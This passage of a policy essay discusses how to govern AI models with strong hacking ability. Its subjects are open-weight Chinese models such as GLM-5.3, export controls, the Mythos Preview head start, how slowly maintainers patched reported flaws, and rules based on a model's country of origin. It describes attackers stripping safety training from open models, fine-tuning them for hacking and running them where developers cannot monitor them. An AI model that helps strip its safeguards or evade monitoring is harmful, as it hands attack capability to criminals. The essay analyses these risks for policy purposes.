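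These scores describe the models without their safeguards, so ordinary customers get less hacking ability than the scores indicate. There is almost no such difference for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai promotes largely on its programming scores, because users can remove its safeguards. A fixed threshold at the level of Mythos Preview would therefore now cover several models that programmers use every day.

### Open models in the federal framework

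The August framework leaves open models out. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* gives a practical reason: the scheme relies on companies that want the US government's goodwill. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration was more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, warned that the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies.

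At the meeting on 4 August, officials told AI executives that they were considering whether to add open-weight models to the framework (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026). Ten days later, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the administration seemed to be looking for ways to regulate these models.

There is a strong case for reviewing American open models before release, because a review can't change anything afterwards. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can still tighten its filters after release. But the government could require or encourage reviews only from developers within its reach, and the strongest open models in AISI's and CAISI's tests are Chinese. If only American open models faced this burden, customers might switch to Chinese ones.

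According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it. The company then released them under a licence that allows almost any use. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai had added filters and monitoring, and had trained the model to refuse malicious requests. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. The filters and monitoring therefore protect only the version that Z.ai hosts.

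### Export controls after publication

Export controls work by stopping a transfer, so they are strongest before publication. A government can forbid a domestic developer from sending unpublished weights abroad or posting them online. Once the weights are public and widely copied, there is no single transfer to stop. American rules have reflected this limit. According to *The open weight paradox*, a January 2025 export rule covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted weights that developers had published.

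Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published if they target the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, since developers need them to train the next model and attackers need them to run many copies. Companies that host models for others are another, because they have premises, bank accounts and a business to lose. Controls on either would not stop a small group from running a downloaded model on its own machines.

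The June directive against Anthropic shows how quickly customers can turn to an alternative. The legal publication Lawfare pointed out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days and marketed it on the promise of borderless access. The directive did not cause the release, since a company cannot train such a model in a few days, but it helped Z.ai advertise the model.

Officials have considered other measures against Chinese models, according to Axios. One is an order that would let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign companies. Zhipu is already on that list, but anyone can still download its GLM-5.3 model. Just Security concluded that export controls in general may buy time but are unlikely to succeed when open releases and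 developer networks span every continent.

### Saxe's case for wide release

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* Saxe describes criminals managing teams of hacking agents on private machines, where no developer can watch them. He draws the opposite conclusion from those who want tighter restrictions, and Saxe set out his case in July:

1. Open models are only a few months behind closed ones, and attackers can make them more useful by removing their safety training and adding training in hacking.
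2. Attackers will avoid relying on closed models, because the developers monitor them and block abuse.
3. Restricting closed models therefore mostly deprives defenders, who outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before they release it.
4. Developers should instead release their best closed models widely, with monitoring, detection of abuse and a rapid response.

He also wants American companies to release stronger open models, even though this would help some attackers. He thinks it is more dangerous for businesses in democracies to run Chinese-controlled models that execute commands on their servers. He believes stopping the spread of hacking ability would take more cooperation between the United States and China than they have managed on Taiwan or Iran.

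The break-in at Hugging Face supports part of this, because the company's responders turned to GLM-5.2 when the safeguards on American models got in their way.

Saxe's second step is the weakest. Skilled groups may well prefer private models, but criminals with little expertise often use whatever is easiest. In the months before an open model catches up, a closed one may be their only source of the newest capabilities. His fourth step also depends on effective monitoring. Fable 5 comes fairly close to what he proposes, although it does not write exploits for the defenders he wants to help.

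### The case for a delay

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because defenders needed a head start. In August it described the restriction as "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities" before similar models reached attackers. AISI calls the same period preparation time. On this view, a restriction can succeed even if it is certain to become obsolete, as long as defenders use that time well.

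Only about 20 weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April and the end of August, when Z.ai's two-week hold on GLM-5.3 was due to expire.

A delay helps only if defenders repair what they find and their customers install the repairs. The repairs may also create a new danger, because every published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can build working exploits from such public clues, which makes the usual period of secrecy before disclosure less effective. If so, defenders need to release patches faster as well as get early access to models.

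### How quickly maintainers fixed the flaws

By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 per cent. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Across all severities, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers in the project's early months, and they had fixed 97, or 6 per cent.

Schneier found it suspicious that almost none of the flaws had been patched. Anthropic explained that most reports were still within the 90 days maintainers customarily get, that some fixes appear without public notice, and that maintainers were overloaded, some of whom had asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so the two weeks Z.ai allowed before releasing GLM-5.3's weights were barely enough for one round of fixes.

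Maintainers fixed 75 serious flaws in the six and a half weeks after 7 April. At that pace they would have fixed roughly 240 by the end of August, whereas Anthropic expected its existing scans to yield nearly 3,900. The pace should have risen as deadlines approached, but Patrick Garrity later counted only 202 flaws marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list. This suggests that the pace did not rise much, unless many fixes went unannounced.

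Companies that repaired their own code did far better. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) estimates that Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes took more than 100 people about two months. Customers of Claude Security patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, which supports Saxe's argument that the model mattered less than having staff who could change the code. The 2,100 may include many minor flaws, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 75 serious ones.

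pancake's own project, radare2, shows what volunteers face. It has more than a million lines of code and essentially one maintainer, who works on it as a hobby. He had already fixed everything that OpenAI's tools found early in the year. In October he applied to Anthropic's free scanning service, and two weeks later 372 reports arrived at one in the morning. He found no false alarms among them. The project's rules call for a fix within 24 hours, but at ten repairs a day he would need more than five weeks.

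Anthropic and its competitors have begun to help with repairs. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the scanner proposes a fix for each flaw. GitHub and Microsoft ran a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026).

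The head start therefore helped large companies with their own security teams a good deal, but it did much less for the volunteers whose software those companies also use. A longer delay would have helped the volunteers only if somebody had paid for the repairs.

### Restriction by country of origin

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report proposing to restrict models by country of origin. Over seven months their staff had questioned Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and inventory.

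The committees found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. They compared the trend with the spread of network equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei. Congress was warned about Huawei in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Chinese equipment. A model is harder to trace than a radio mast because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. The committees recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open models that can compete on price.

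Congress was already considering a bill with some of the same aims. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September that the bill was meant to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

Restriction by origin and restriction by hacking ability can treat the same model in opposite ways:

| Model | Rule based on Chinese origin | Rule based on hacking ability |
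|---|---|---|
| A weak Chinese model that sorts customers' messages | Restricted | Allowed |
| GLM-5.3 | Restricted | Restricted |
| An American open model that hacks as well as GLM-5.3 | Allowed | Restricted |
| A weak American model | Allowed | Allowed |

Rules about a model's origin protect the company using it from the risk of depending on a foreign supplier or running software with hidden flaws, while rules about hacking ability protect everyone else from the model's user. The committees' report deals with both dangers, and its warning about GLM-5.3 concerns hacking ability. But its main remedies apply to American customers, who mostly want to answer support messages and write code.

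Attackers have no reason to obey a purchasing rule. The committees themselves describe break-ins at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Barring the banks from using Chinese AI would not have stopped those break-ins.
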